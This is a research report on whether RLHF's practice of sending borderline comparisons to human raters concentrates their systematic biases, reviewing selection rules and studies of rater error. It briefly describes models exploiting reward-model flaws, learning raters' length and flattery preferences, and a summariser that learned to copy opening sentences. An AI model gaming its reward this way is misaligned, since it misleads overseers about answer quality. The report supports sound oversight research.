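# Do borderline cases concentrate the systematic errors of human raters?

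## Background: how human judgements train a model and why hard cases are chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers turned to it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but most people can pick the better of two. Each judgement costs money, so developers look for the cases where one will improve the model most. Much of the research recommends borderline cases, where the model in training, or the scoring system that guides it, barely favours one answer over the other.

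Cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for the human rater. Random mistakes on these cases do limited harm, but raters may also err consistently in one direction, for example by favouring the longer or more confident answer. Choosing hard cases to reduce the number of labels needed could then also build that bias into the training data.

### From a comparison to a trained model

Training on human judgements starts with comparisons, in which an evaluator sees a prompt and two candidate answers and decides which answer is better. A human evaluator is called a rater, and an AI model doing the same job is called a judge. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbot answers. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob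 Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer. The label records only that choice, so it cannot show whether the rater based it on the right name, the fuller sentence or the note of caution.

Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which shares the survey's title, that comparing answers is much easier than writing a good one from scratch. But both answers may be wrong, and the label records only which one the rater found better. Some developers ask raters to grade the difference on a scale from "much better" to "slightly better", but they commonly reduce the grade to a win or loss before training, so a hesitant choice counts as much as a confident one.

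Raters cannot look at every answer a model might give, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their verdicts. It is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number, the score. The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to verdicts:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning. A gap of 4 points gives 98%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 102 and 101 would also give 73%.

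Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible. Each verdict raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, in proportion to the probability that the reward model had given to the opposite result. If the model gave A a 73% chance of winning, a verdict for A widens the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.27, while a verdict for B narrows it with a strength of 0.73. When the scores are tied, the strength is 0.5 either way, and only the rater's choice determines the direction. The trained model estimates what raters would pick, so its scores track quality only as far as the raters' picks do.

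In the last stage the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Without a constraint, this process tends to find answers that exploit flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore maximise the average score minus τ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. A larger τ means a heavier penalty for moving away. The exact optimum is found by multiplying each answer's original probability by e^(score/τ), then rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one. A lighter penalty therefore turns the same difference in score into a larger difference in behaviour. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by one point, the better-scoring answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when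 τ is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when τ is 0.5.

Some newer methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation, fits the language model to the comparisons in one step. It uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, as Liu and colleagues show, so errors in the labels can affect the language model here too.

### Why developers spend labels where the model is undecided

Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a single human comparison costs from about $1 to more than $10, while a judgement from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. A small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000 and might deliver its labels over six weeks. Labels work best when the answers being compared come from the model in training or a closely related one, so developers need to buy new labels for each new generation of the model.

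In active learning, an algorithm chooses which examples to label, using a procedure called the selection rule. The reason for being selective follows from the Bradley-Terry formula. If p is the predicted chance that A wins, the information in one verdict is p × (1 − p), multiplied by a factor that grows with the difference between the two answers. At p = 0.5, p × (1 − p) is 0.25. At p = 0.98 it is about 0.02, so a verdict provides roughly a thirteenth as much information if the second factor is the same. The second factor matters because two nearly identical answers also have p near 0.5, but a verdict between them provides very little information.

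This calculation assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley-Terry formula applied to the true scores, so a rater who picks the worse answer does so by chance. The standard argument for choosing hard cases therefore assumes that raters make no systematic errors, which are the errors this report examines.

Choosing hard cases for labelling is as old as RLHF itself. In the original formulation, according to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), people labelled the comparisons on which several reward models disagreed most. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applied the same principle to a language model with nine billion parameters. For each prompt, the model generated sixteen answers, an ensemble of 100 small scoring networks rated every possible pair, and the pair with the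 widest spread of predictions was sent for labelling. On a question about the sentiment of a comment, the pair with the least spread was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."; the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." The second pair is a better use of a rater's time because its answers differ in meaning.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the method matched standard RLHF on 200,000, which would save between $180,000 and $1.8 million at Lambert's prices. Part of the gain came from updating the model continuously, which beat the standard procedure even when the pairs were chosen at random. The experiment replaced human raters with a larger reward model, which Google had trained on real human feedback. Each verdict was drawn at random using the Bradley-Terry formula, so the simulated raters' errors were random by construction. The same reward model scored the finished models, so if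 it gave long answers higher scores for their length, the experiment would have counted length as quality.

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft project, sent only the hard cases to people. A general-purpose language model labelled a whole dataset, a reward model trained on those labels flagged the ones that fitted badly, and human labels replaced some of them. The result was as accurate as labelling everything by hand, with 6–7% of the human effort. The paper measured accuracy as agreement with the full set of human labels, so a bias shared by all the raters would have counted as correct.

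Results with real crowds are less encouraging, at least outside language. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested active learning on simulated control tasks. With labels from a crowd of people, no method did better when it chose its comparisons than when it drew them at random. All the methods fitted those labels poorly, so we can't tell whether the cause was scattered mistakes or a bias the raters shared. The result suggests that savings measured with simulated raters may not carry over to human ones.

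### Random and systematic error

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) divides labelling mistakes into random and systematic errors. Random errors have no preferred direction and come from ambiguous material or from people who judge the same thing differently on different days. Systematic errors, or bias, depart from the right answer in a consistent way.

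Suppose eleven raters compare two answers, and each independently has a 70% chance of picking the better one. The majority will be right 92% of the time. Now suppose the better answer is short and hedged, the worse one is long and confident, and each rater's chance drops to 40%. The majority will then be right only 25% of the time, so the developer would do better to ask a single rater. This is the downside of Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury theorems* traces the theorem's conclusion, that large groups find the truth, to two premises: voters err independently, and they are competent. Adding more voters does not help when the second premise is false.

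Agreement among raters does not reveal the problem either, because the stronger a bias they share, the closer they come to unanimity on the wrong verdict. A blind spot is a kind of case on which evaluators share a systematic error without noticing it. Finding one requires reference labels from a more trusted source, such as experts with time and tools.

Training a reward model pools thousands of comparisons, so random errors cancel without the developer needing eleven votes on each one. Systematic errors do not cancel. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, calculate the effect for raters whose judgement shifts under stress. If a fifth of the labels come from such raters, and stress moves their choices by 15 percentage points, the pooled preference moves by 3 points however many labels the developer collects. These figures are illustrative, since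 nobody has measured this effect in RLHF, but the arithmetic holds for any bias. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, concludes that developers can reduce random errors by sampling more answers but can avoid a systematic error only by asking different questions.

Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is high in noise and low in bias, and AI data is the reverse. If that held everywhere, hard cases would mostly add noise, which a larger budget would fix. But Lambert also warns that human comparisons favour flattery, length and certain openings, and that these preferences can easily pass to the trained model. Both claims can be true if the rule describes an average over all comparisons. We can't tell from such an average how biased raters are on the small share of comparisons that a selection rule picks out.

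### Three questions in place of one

Whether borderline cases concentrate raters' systematic errors is a chain of three questions, and the evidence can answer each of them separately.

The selected cases may carry more wrong labels than a random sample would, but they need not. A case is borderline when the model is uncertain about it, which doesn't always make it hard for a human. For example, a reward model that cannot add may score two totals about equally, even though any rater with a calculator can tell which is right. UK AISI raises the possibility that in debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human, the questions that finally reach the human cluster where people make mistakes. Suppose raters would err on 2% of all cases and a selection rule sends them 5% of the cases. In the worst case, every error falls inside that 5%, and 40% of the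 labels are wrong.

The effect of wrong labels on a reward model depends on whether they lean one way, not only on how many there are. Suppose raters make 100 comparisons of a long answer with a short one, the long answer is better in 50 of them, and the raters get 20 labels wrong. If ten mistakes favour each side, the long answer still wins 50 times, and a reward model whose only input is length would learn no preference for either. If all 20 mistakes favour the long answer, it wins 70 times, and the Bradley-Terry fit gives length a bonus of 0.85 points. The error rate is 20% in both cases, so a study that reports only how often raters disagree with experts cannot show whether the errors lean one way.

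A lean in those labels can fade during training, because the selected cases may be a small part of the training data and the KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point. It can also grow, as in the example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, where a shift in preference from 50% to 53% becomes a gap of only 0.12 points in the reward model. With τ at 0.1, the formula for the ideal solution turns that gap into more than a threefold change in the odds of one answer against the other.

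Selecting hard cases can amplify a bias or expose it. Selection amplifies a bias if it pushes the trained model further towards the raters' bias than the same number of randomly chosen cases would. The comparison is with random cases because raters are biased on ordinary cases too, and a model that learns to favour longer answers from hard cases might have learned this just as strongly from easy ones. Selection exposes a bias if it makes the bias easier to detect and measure. One batch of hard cases can do both. Training on the raters' uncorrected labels risks amplifying the bias, but comparing those labels with reference labels can show where the raters went wrong and in which direction.

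## What selection rules treat as a borderline case

A selection rule scores every candidate comparison, or every possible batch of them, and sends the highest-scoring ones to the raters. The common rules compute different scores, so they select different "hard" cases from the same pool.

### Smallest margin and highest entropy

The simplest rule selects the comparisons whose two answers have the closest scores. A popular variant selects those whose predicted verdict has the highest entropy, −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that answer A wins. Entropy peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. With only two answers, both rules rank comparisons in the same order. Both take little compute because they need only one reward model.

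In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) plotted the comparisons that each rule selected in a toy problem, where answers were points on a plane and the reward had two peaks. The entropy rule mostly paired points with similar rewards. A rule that maximises the score difference paired extreme points with many others.

The near-ties in a pool can all be of one kind. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, built a pool of 100 comparisons, 40 of which were near-ties whose answers differed in much the same way. The smallest-margin rule mostly selected those 40 and left the model's predictions uncertain on many of the easy comparisons. If raters were biased on that kind of near-tie, the rule would have collected mostly biased labels.

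Some researchers measure the margin in the evaluator's ratings instead of the reward model's scores. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, call a comparison difficult when its two answers have similar ratings. In two popular datasets, both rated by language models, about half the pairs differ by less than one point. A small margin means that the evaluator had almost no preference, but the model in training may still strongly favor one answer.

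### Disagreement within an ensemble

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) built an ensemble, a group of reward models that differ slightly in how they were set up. They made several copies of one pretrained language model, gave each copy a new random final layer, and trained each on a different random half of the human comparisons. They then selected the comparisons on which the models' predictions had the highest variance.

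Suppose all four members of an ensemble give answer A a 50% chance. Entropy is at its maximum but the variance is zero, so the ensemble rule does not select the case. If two members give it 10% and two give it 90%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and the case goes to the raters. We'd expect unanimous 50% predictions for two paraphrases of the same answer. Opposed predictions suggest that the labels collected so far are compatible with either verdict.

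Models can differ widely in the probability they give a label and still agree on which label is most likely. For example, models that give A a 60%, 75% and 95% chance all pick A. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) reports that active learning gained most from a measure that stays at zero while the plausible models agree on the most likely label.

An ensemble can also help avoid borderline cases. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) used one to put upper and lower bounds on each answer's score. One rule they tested selects the pair with the widest bounds on its win probability. Two rules of their own select pairs with a large predicted quality gap, because earlier work had suggested that models learn more from such pairs. With these two rules, raters will see few near-ties if the predicted gaps are roughly right.

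As in majority voting, the members of an ensemble can share a mistake. Gleave and Irving checked this by training a stand-in for the human raters on the full dataset, so that they knew the true probability of every verdict. The correlation between the ensemble's variance and its error was at most 0.36. They suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model. A gap in knowledge that every member shares produces no disagreement, so the rule won't find it.

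### Optimal experimental design

Entropy and variance score each comparison separately, but two informative comparisons may give the model the same information. Methods from optimal experimental design, a branch of statistics, therefore score whole sets of comparisons. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of an answer's features and look for the set that would give the most precise estimates of the weights.

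Each comparison contributes a matrix, p(1 − p) × d dᵀ, where d lists the difference between the two answers on each feature. These matrices sum to the Fisher information. The most common version, D-optimal design, picks the set of comparisons whose Fisher information has the largest determinant, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

Suppose there are two features, accuracy and length, and p is always 0.5. Two comparisons that each differ by one unit in length and not at all in accuracy provide a total of 0.5 units of information about length and zero about accuracy. The determinant is the product of these totals, which is zero. If one of the comparisons instead differs by one unit in accuracy alone, the total is 0.25 for each feature and the determinant is 0.0625. The rule selects this mixed set because the first set provides no information about accuracy.

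The chosen pairs need not be near-ties. At p = 0.8 the factor p(1 − p) is 0.16 instead of 0.25, but if the two answers differ one and a half times as much, the comparison contributes 0.16 × 1.5² = 0.36, against 0.25 for the near-tie. Zhao and Jun object that standard designs select pairs only by how uncertain the score gap is, regardless of whether the winner is in doubt. Their rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from its margin of error. A gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5 gets 0.3 and goes to a rater, while a gap of 3 with a margin of 2.5 gets −0.5 because the winner is already clear. The rule therefore favors near-ties again, but only those whose winner is still uncertain under the model.

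Selection can also stop an evaluator's errors from cancelling out, even when the selected cases are no harder for the evaluator. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive this for AI judges in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*. They multiply the judge's error on each comparison (its probability of preferring answer A minus the human probability) by the difference between the two answers on some feature, then average the results. This average can be zero over the whole pool but far from zero over the selected comparisons.

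For example, suppose a judge overrates long answers by 10 percentage points on factual questions and underrates them by 10 points on creative ones. In a pool with equal numbers of both, the errors cancel. If the selection rule picks a set that is 80% factual questions, the judge overrates long answers by 6 points on average. The same algebra applies to any evaluator compared with a target, so it should hold equally for human raters measured against experts.

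### High loss on held-out data

Some rules apply after labelling and decide which comparisons to keep for training. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) split a dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half, and measured how badly each model predicted the labels in the other half, using the loss −log p, where p is now the probability the model gives to the recorded winner. They repeated the split three times, averaged the three losses for each comparison, and called the comparisons with the highest averages difficult.

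The loss is 0.69 when the model gives the recorded winner a 50% chance, and 2.3 when it gives the winner only a 10% chance. The cases at the top of this ranking are therefore ones where the model's prediction contradicts the label, so they are not borderline in the sense that the model is undecided.

Such a conflict could mean that the label is wrong. To test this, Gao and colleagues reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of comparisons in one dataset. Training on these comparisons still made the model worse, so they concluded that mislabelling was not the main cause. They think many of the cases were beyond the model's ability, since larger models could make use of more of them. But the test can't rule out a large minority of wrong labels, because if 30% were wrong, reversing every label would make 70% wrong.

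A consistent bias creates a further problem for this rule. If raters usually favour the longer answer, a model trained on their labels learns the same preference, so the biased labels have a low loss. Losses are high on comparisons that the shorter answer won, including those where the raters were right. A developer who discards these cases as "difficult" could therefore remove the evidence against the bias.

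### Five ways for a case to be hard

None of these numbers reveals why a case is hard. Take a question about the maximum daily dose of a painkiller:

- The two answers may give the same correct dose in different words, so that neither is really better.
- They may give different doses, and the reward model may not know which is right, although any rater can read it off the packet.
- They may disagree about a rare interaction with another drug, which a pharmacist would need an hour to look up.
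- One may be a single line and the other a page of advice, and raters may differ in which they want.
- A rater may have misread a figure and marked the wrong winner.

A reward model might score the two answers about equally in any of the first four cases. The misread figure matters only to rules that use the label. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that fatigue, task instructions, expertise and disagreement about values all influence labels. It adds that the Bradley-Terry formula is useful because it is simple, though it does not capture all these influences.

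### Reducible and irreducible uncertainty

Statisticians sort these causes by whether more data would help. Reducible (epistemic) uncertainty comes from what the model hasn't learned yet and shrinks as labels are added. Irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty comes from randomness in the raters' verdicts. For example, if raters split evenly between two answers, even a perfect reward model will predict 50%.

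The smallest-margin and entropy rules use total uncertainty and can't separate its reducible and irreducible parts. In Gleave and Irving's data, which were human comparisons of summaries, the irreducible part varied widely between comparisons and was often large enough to obscure the reducible part. They conjecture that the smallest-margin rule did no better than random choice because it favoured comparisons with high irreducible uncertainty, where the verdict was close to a coin toss.

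Researchers don't always agree on what a single model's entropy measures. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025), a paper on models that score single steps of reasoning, uses it to estimate irreducible uncertainty. Gleave and Irving treat it as total uncertainty. Their reading is safer, because an untrained model that predicts 50% for everything has maximum entropy, most of which training will remove.

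*Sample Noise Impact on Active Learning* (Abraham and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) tries to remove the irreducible part of a model's uncertainty. Its "informed" rule subtracts the current model's confidence from that of an ideal classifier. If the model is 50% sure of an example and the ideal classifier is 55% sure, labeling the example can raise the model's confidence by 5 points; if the ideal classifier is 95% sure, labeling can raise it by 45. The paper approximates the ideal classifier with one trained on all the labels, which is possible in an experiment but not in practice.

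One test used artificial data in which half the clusters had random labels that no model could learn. Unlearnable examples made up 50% of the examples chosen by random selection, 39% of those chosen by the ordinary low-confidence rule, and 10% of those chosen by the informed rule. The researchers were surprised that the low-confidence rule chose fewer of them than random selection did. The informed rule didn't improve accuracy, apparently because the examples it chose were too alike.

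On real images, the ordinary rule behaved more as the theory predicts. In CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, a classifier trained on separate data got 56% of the images selected by the ordinary rule right, compared with 69% of those selected at random and 89% of those selected by the informed rule. Whether a simple rule selects noisy cases seems to depend on the data.

Reducible and irreducible uncertainty are hard to separate, even with estimates designed for the purpose. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) compared such estimates with human disagreement about the emotion on a face. The estimate of irreducible uncertainty correlated with disagreement, as it should, at 0.66, but the estimate of reducible uncertainty correlated almost as strongly, at 0.59. For emotions in text, *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical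 SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) found a weaker correlation between irreducible uncertainty and disagreement, 0.49 on the validation data and 0.34 on the test data.

Perfectly separating reducible from irreducible uncertainty would still not address systematic error. If nine raters in ten are misled by a confident wrong answer, their verdicts are highly predictable, so the irreducible uncertainty is low. A classifier trained on all the labels would learn to predict the wrong answer with 90% confidence, and the informed rule would treat the case as low in noise and well worth labeling.

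### When raters want different things

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why raters disagree, using two datasets that kept each rater's verdict. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons. Four raters judged each one, saying which answer was better and whether the difference was slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons, and three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the comparisons with high disagreement, but the team put them back.

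One analysis of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets counted a comparison as diverging if raters disagreed about the winner, unless every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. In 11% of all MultiPref comparisons and 15% of all HelpSteer2 comparisons, each answer had at least one rater who found it significantly better.

The team drew up a list of ten causes from 100 diverging comparisons in each dataset. Three authors then classified 50 new ones from each, with moderate agreement (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). A comparison could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

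| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task underspecified | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusal: one answer complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal: both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
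| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Differences in length were the most common cause of disagreement between raters in both datasets. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one answer was 356 words long while the other was 53. Raters also disagreed when a task was underspecified and had more than one sensible reading. When told to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, one model described itself as a robust and scalable database, while another printed only a command prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual raters' preferences rather than mistakes.

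Reward models handled these divided comparisons much like the others. A model trained on the average HelpSteer2 scores separated the two answers by 1.57 points when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when they agreed on a tie, 1.22 when they diverged, and 1.34 when they had strong opposing preferences. On MultiPref, AI judges named a winner about as often in diverging comparisons (74%) as in those with high agreement (73%).

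A small gap between a reward model's scores for two responses is a poor guide to whether people disagree about them. Zhang and colleagues tested this guide using AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided comparison above a randomly chosen other one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Six standard reward models, including two large public ones, scored between 0.40 and 0.49. Training on every rater's verdict instead of the majority's didn't help. Ties that raters agree on may partly explain the low scores, since they have small gaps but no dispute. A rule that selected the comparisons with the smallest gaps under these models would not have concentrated the ones that divide people.

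The team did better with reward models that predict a spread of opinion as well as an average. These had an AUROC of up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2, and were about as accurate as standard models at predicting which answer raters preferred. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) has since developed the approach on four datasets. One version of the method compares the score gap with the predicted spread, much like Zhao and Jun's rule. But their margin of error shrinks as the developer collects more labels, while real differences in taste remain.

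### Which kinds of hardness let bias in

Rater bias is least likely to affect labels when a case is borderline because the model lacks knowledge that the raters have. If the missing fact is a medicine's dose, for example, raters can read it on the packet, and their labels correct the model.

Raters are most prone to systematic error on claims that are hard to check. When they can't tell which answer is right, they have to rely on other clues, and if they all use the same one, they make the same mistakes. Gleave and Irving recall an early project that collected 60,000 comparisons of article summaries and produced a model that copied the opening sentences. The project's researchers blamed raters under time pressure, who had used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. An ensemble can't distinguish claims that raters can check from those they can't, because its members may disagree about both.

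Near-equal answers are a milder case. Choosing the slightly worse one does little harm, but when two answers are almost equal in quality, even a slight preference for longer answers, if raters share it, can determine which one they choose.

Differences in taste are not errors, because there is no right answer, but they can still bias a reward model. If 60% of raters prefer the longer answer in each of 100 comparisons, it wins 60% of the individual labels but all 100 of the majority labels. The developer should then ask whose taste the model ought to follow. Experts can't settle that by supplying reference labels, since they would only add their own preferences. Because differences in taste aren't errors, a study that counts every departure from an expert's choice as a mistake will also overstate how often raters err. In Zhang and colleagues' samples, errors in an answer played a part in only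 14% of the disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. The study looked only at comparisons on which raters disagreed, so these figures leave out any error that all the raters made together.

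## How often human raters err on hard cases

Several studies have checked people's answers against reference labels, and some also record which cases an AI model found hard.

### Whether people find the same cases hard

Human raters often err on hard cases. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, gave 120 people the start and end of very short stories and asked which of two explanations fitted each story better. Across 160 such puzzles, they chose correctly 78.8% of the time. They scored 82.5% on the puzzles that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8%, slightly worse than guessing, on the ones it missed. Those averages imply that R1 missed only about 17 puzzles, but people scored similarly, at 48.7%, on the puzzles that at least three-quarters of the eight models failed.

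Models also disagree with people more often on cases that people are unsure about. In one labelling task in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), annotators were unsure about 21 of 100 cases. Five models disagreed with the human consensus on 24–48% of those cases, compared with 4–10% of the clear ones. Because the consensus counted as the correct answer, some of the disagreements on the 21 cases may be due to human mistakes.

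Models sometimes fail on items that people find easy and succeed on items that people find hard. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words such as "data" and "papa" that over 80% of people found in a word puzzle and models missed more than 92% of the time. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a test on 200 Dutch word puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles on which all three human judgments were wrong. The researchers checked these puzzles by hand and found no single explanation. A smaller model, Aya Expanse 32B, followed the human pattern more closely, solving 18% of the puzzles that people always missed and 47% of those they always got right.

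Rating an answer differs from solving a puzzle, however. Having an answer to check can make the task easier, but a fluent wrong answer can mislead a rater who would have done better without it.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how well people check facts, both overall and on cases where an AI judge was unsure. They took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three raters specially trained in fact-checking labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority verdict became the reference label.

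The researchers then hired 475 people through Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to check the same sentences using web searches. They had screened these raters for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking. The raters checked about 25 sentences an hour, and the analysis used an average of 5.5 verdicts per sentence. The researchers counted "Can't confidently assess" as an error.

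The AI judge was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained to split a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations and reach a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the majority verdict of the remaining 33 or so. The judge's confidence was the share of runs that agreed with that verdict, so it ranged from 50% for an even split to 100% for unanimity. Ranking sentences from lowest to highest confidence therefore gives the same order as the entropy rule.

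On 280 sentences the confidence was 62% or lower. The last column below follows from the other two.

| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 low-confidence sentences | Other 1,638 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% | 82% |
| AI judge | 87.7% | 60.5% | 92% |

People made more mistakes where the AI was unsure, with an error rate of 29% on the 280 low-confidence sentences and 18% on the rest, a ratio of about 1.6. An appendix gives their overall accuracy as 84.7% instead of 80.6%, which would make the ratio 2.2. The AI's error rate rose much more steeply, from 8% to 40%, so people were 11 points more accurate than the AI on the low-confidence sentences, despite being 7 points less accurate overall. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, higher than either achieved alone.

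The 280 sentences made up 15% of the set but contained 22% of the human errors (27% on the appendix's figure) and 47% of the AI's. Human errors were only mildly concentrated in these sentences, far from the worst case that UK AISI's concern about debate suggests, in which every human error falls among the selected cases.

A few features of the study limit how far these numbers apply to RLHF. The team picked the 62% threshold because it gave the best combined accuracy on these same sentences, which probably overstates the human lead slightly. The raters also judged single sentences as true or false, whereas raters comparing two answers weigh accuracy together with style and completeness. Finally, the judge whose uncertainty was measured had a search engine. A reward model without one would presumably be unsure about many facts that a rater could look up in seconds, and we'd expect fewer human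 errors on those.

### How far human and AI errors overlap

People can beat an AI on its hard cases only if they correctly judge some of the cases it gets wrong. Jain and colleagues checked this using individual verdicts from a second wave of raters on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Raters were correct on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI got right and on 61.5% of those it got wrong. If the two sets of errors were independent, these figures would be about equal. The ten-point gap shows that some sentences were hard for both, though raters were still usually right where the AI was wrong.

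*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) found that, in a more demanding task, human specialists and an AI checker erred on the same claims about as often as chance would predict. PhD-level specialists verified claims in long AI-written research reports, including 143 hidden test claims, 120 of which the researchers had made false by altering genuine sentences. Working alone, the specialists classified 60.8% of the test claims correctly, and the first AI checker in the study classified 73% correctly. Both were wrong on 11.2% of the claims, compared with the 10.7% expected if their errors were independent. However, a model's own mistakes might fool people and models more often than these planted errors did.

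The overlap therefore ranges from none in DeepFact to some in the DeepMind study and a lot in Arthur's story puzzles. It probably depends on why the AI fails. If the AI lacks a document that the rater can find, the rater has no particular reason to fail too. In the story puzzles, people and models had the same two sentences to work from and nothing to look up.

A selection rule also has to rely on the AI's uncertainty because it can't detect the AI's errors directly. In the DeepMind study, the AI was right about 60% of the time when its confidence was low, but a little over half of its mistakes, about 125, came on sentences where its confidence was higher. A rule based on uncertainty would never have sent those sentences to a person. So even when human and AI errors overlap strongly, as in the story puzzles, the link between human errors and the cases raters receive can be weaker.

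### Checking answers as questions get harder

In an earlier *Nature* study, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) varied question difficulty directly. They tested models from 2020 to 2023, up to GPT-4, on addition, anagrams, the geography of cities, science questions, and practical jobs such as reformatting a schedule. They surveyed people about how hard the questions were and used the answers to score each question from 0 to 100, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scored 35, unscrambling "ngiotuq" scored 50, and one graduate-level chemistry question scored almost 100.

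In a second survey, participants classified a model's outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure. The researchers were most worried about wrong answers that people marked as correct. Such errors were rare enough to be safe only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. In the other three tasks, no level of difficulty was safe. Participants could tell which questions were hard, but they did not reject more of the answers to those questions, and they often accepted wrong ones.

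How hard a question is to answer is a poor guide to how hard its answers are to rate. Solving a sixteen-letter anagram may take a long time, but checking a proposed solution takes seconds. Naming the largest city within 98 km of a small Spanish town is also hard, but checking an answer without a map is nearly as hard.

Raters can wrongly approve more answers to hard questions even if they are equally good at spotting wrong answers at every level of difficulty. Suppose they accept 30% of wrong answers, and the model is wrong on 10% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. They would then wrongly approve 3% of all answers to the easy questions and 18% of all answers to the hard ones. Part of any rise in bad labels on hard cases may therefore come from the model giving more wrong answers.

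Zhou and colleagues' participants were mostly non-experts, and the models in the study are long out of date. Current models make far fewer mistakes on tasks like these. It is less clear whether people have become any better at catching the mistakes that remain, since those may be harder to spot.

### Expertise, practice and time

Hiring experts may not avoid the problem. The specialists in DeepFact got 39% of the test claims wrong while reporting high confidence. Each had published peer-reviewed work as first author in the field, chose the three reports out of six that they felt most confident about, and knew that full payment depended on passing hidden tests. Huang and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of the task, since verifying a single claim can take hours and the evidence may be scattered over several papers. Accuracy later reached 90.9% when the specialists reviewed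 evidence gathered by AI checkers, so they could recognise most of these errors once they saw the right material.

Self-declared expertise may help even less. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compared annotators who had to decide whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English scored 68.5%, compared with 69.0% for other crowdworkers and 80.8% for local students with relevant training. The paper suggests that Prolific's question about "English language" expertise didn't make clear that it meant linguistics.

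The task can matter more than the rater's credentials. In *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a study of how people and models evaluate explanations, average accuracy ranged from about 52% on essay scoring to almost 84% on reading comprehension. Professional language assessors did worse than the researchers had expected, and carefully selected and trained contractors could match them.

Practice helped more reliably, at least in the DeepMind study. When the team returned to the same pool of raters for a third wave, individual accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and from 67.3% in the second wave to 74.1% on the low-confidence sentences. Raters were still almost nine points less accurate on the low-confidence sentences than on the full set.

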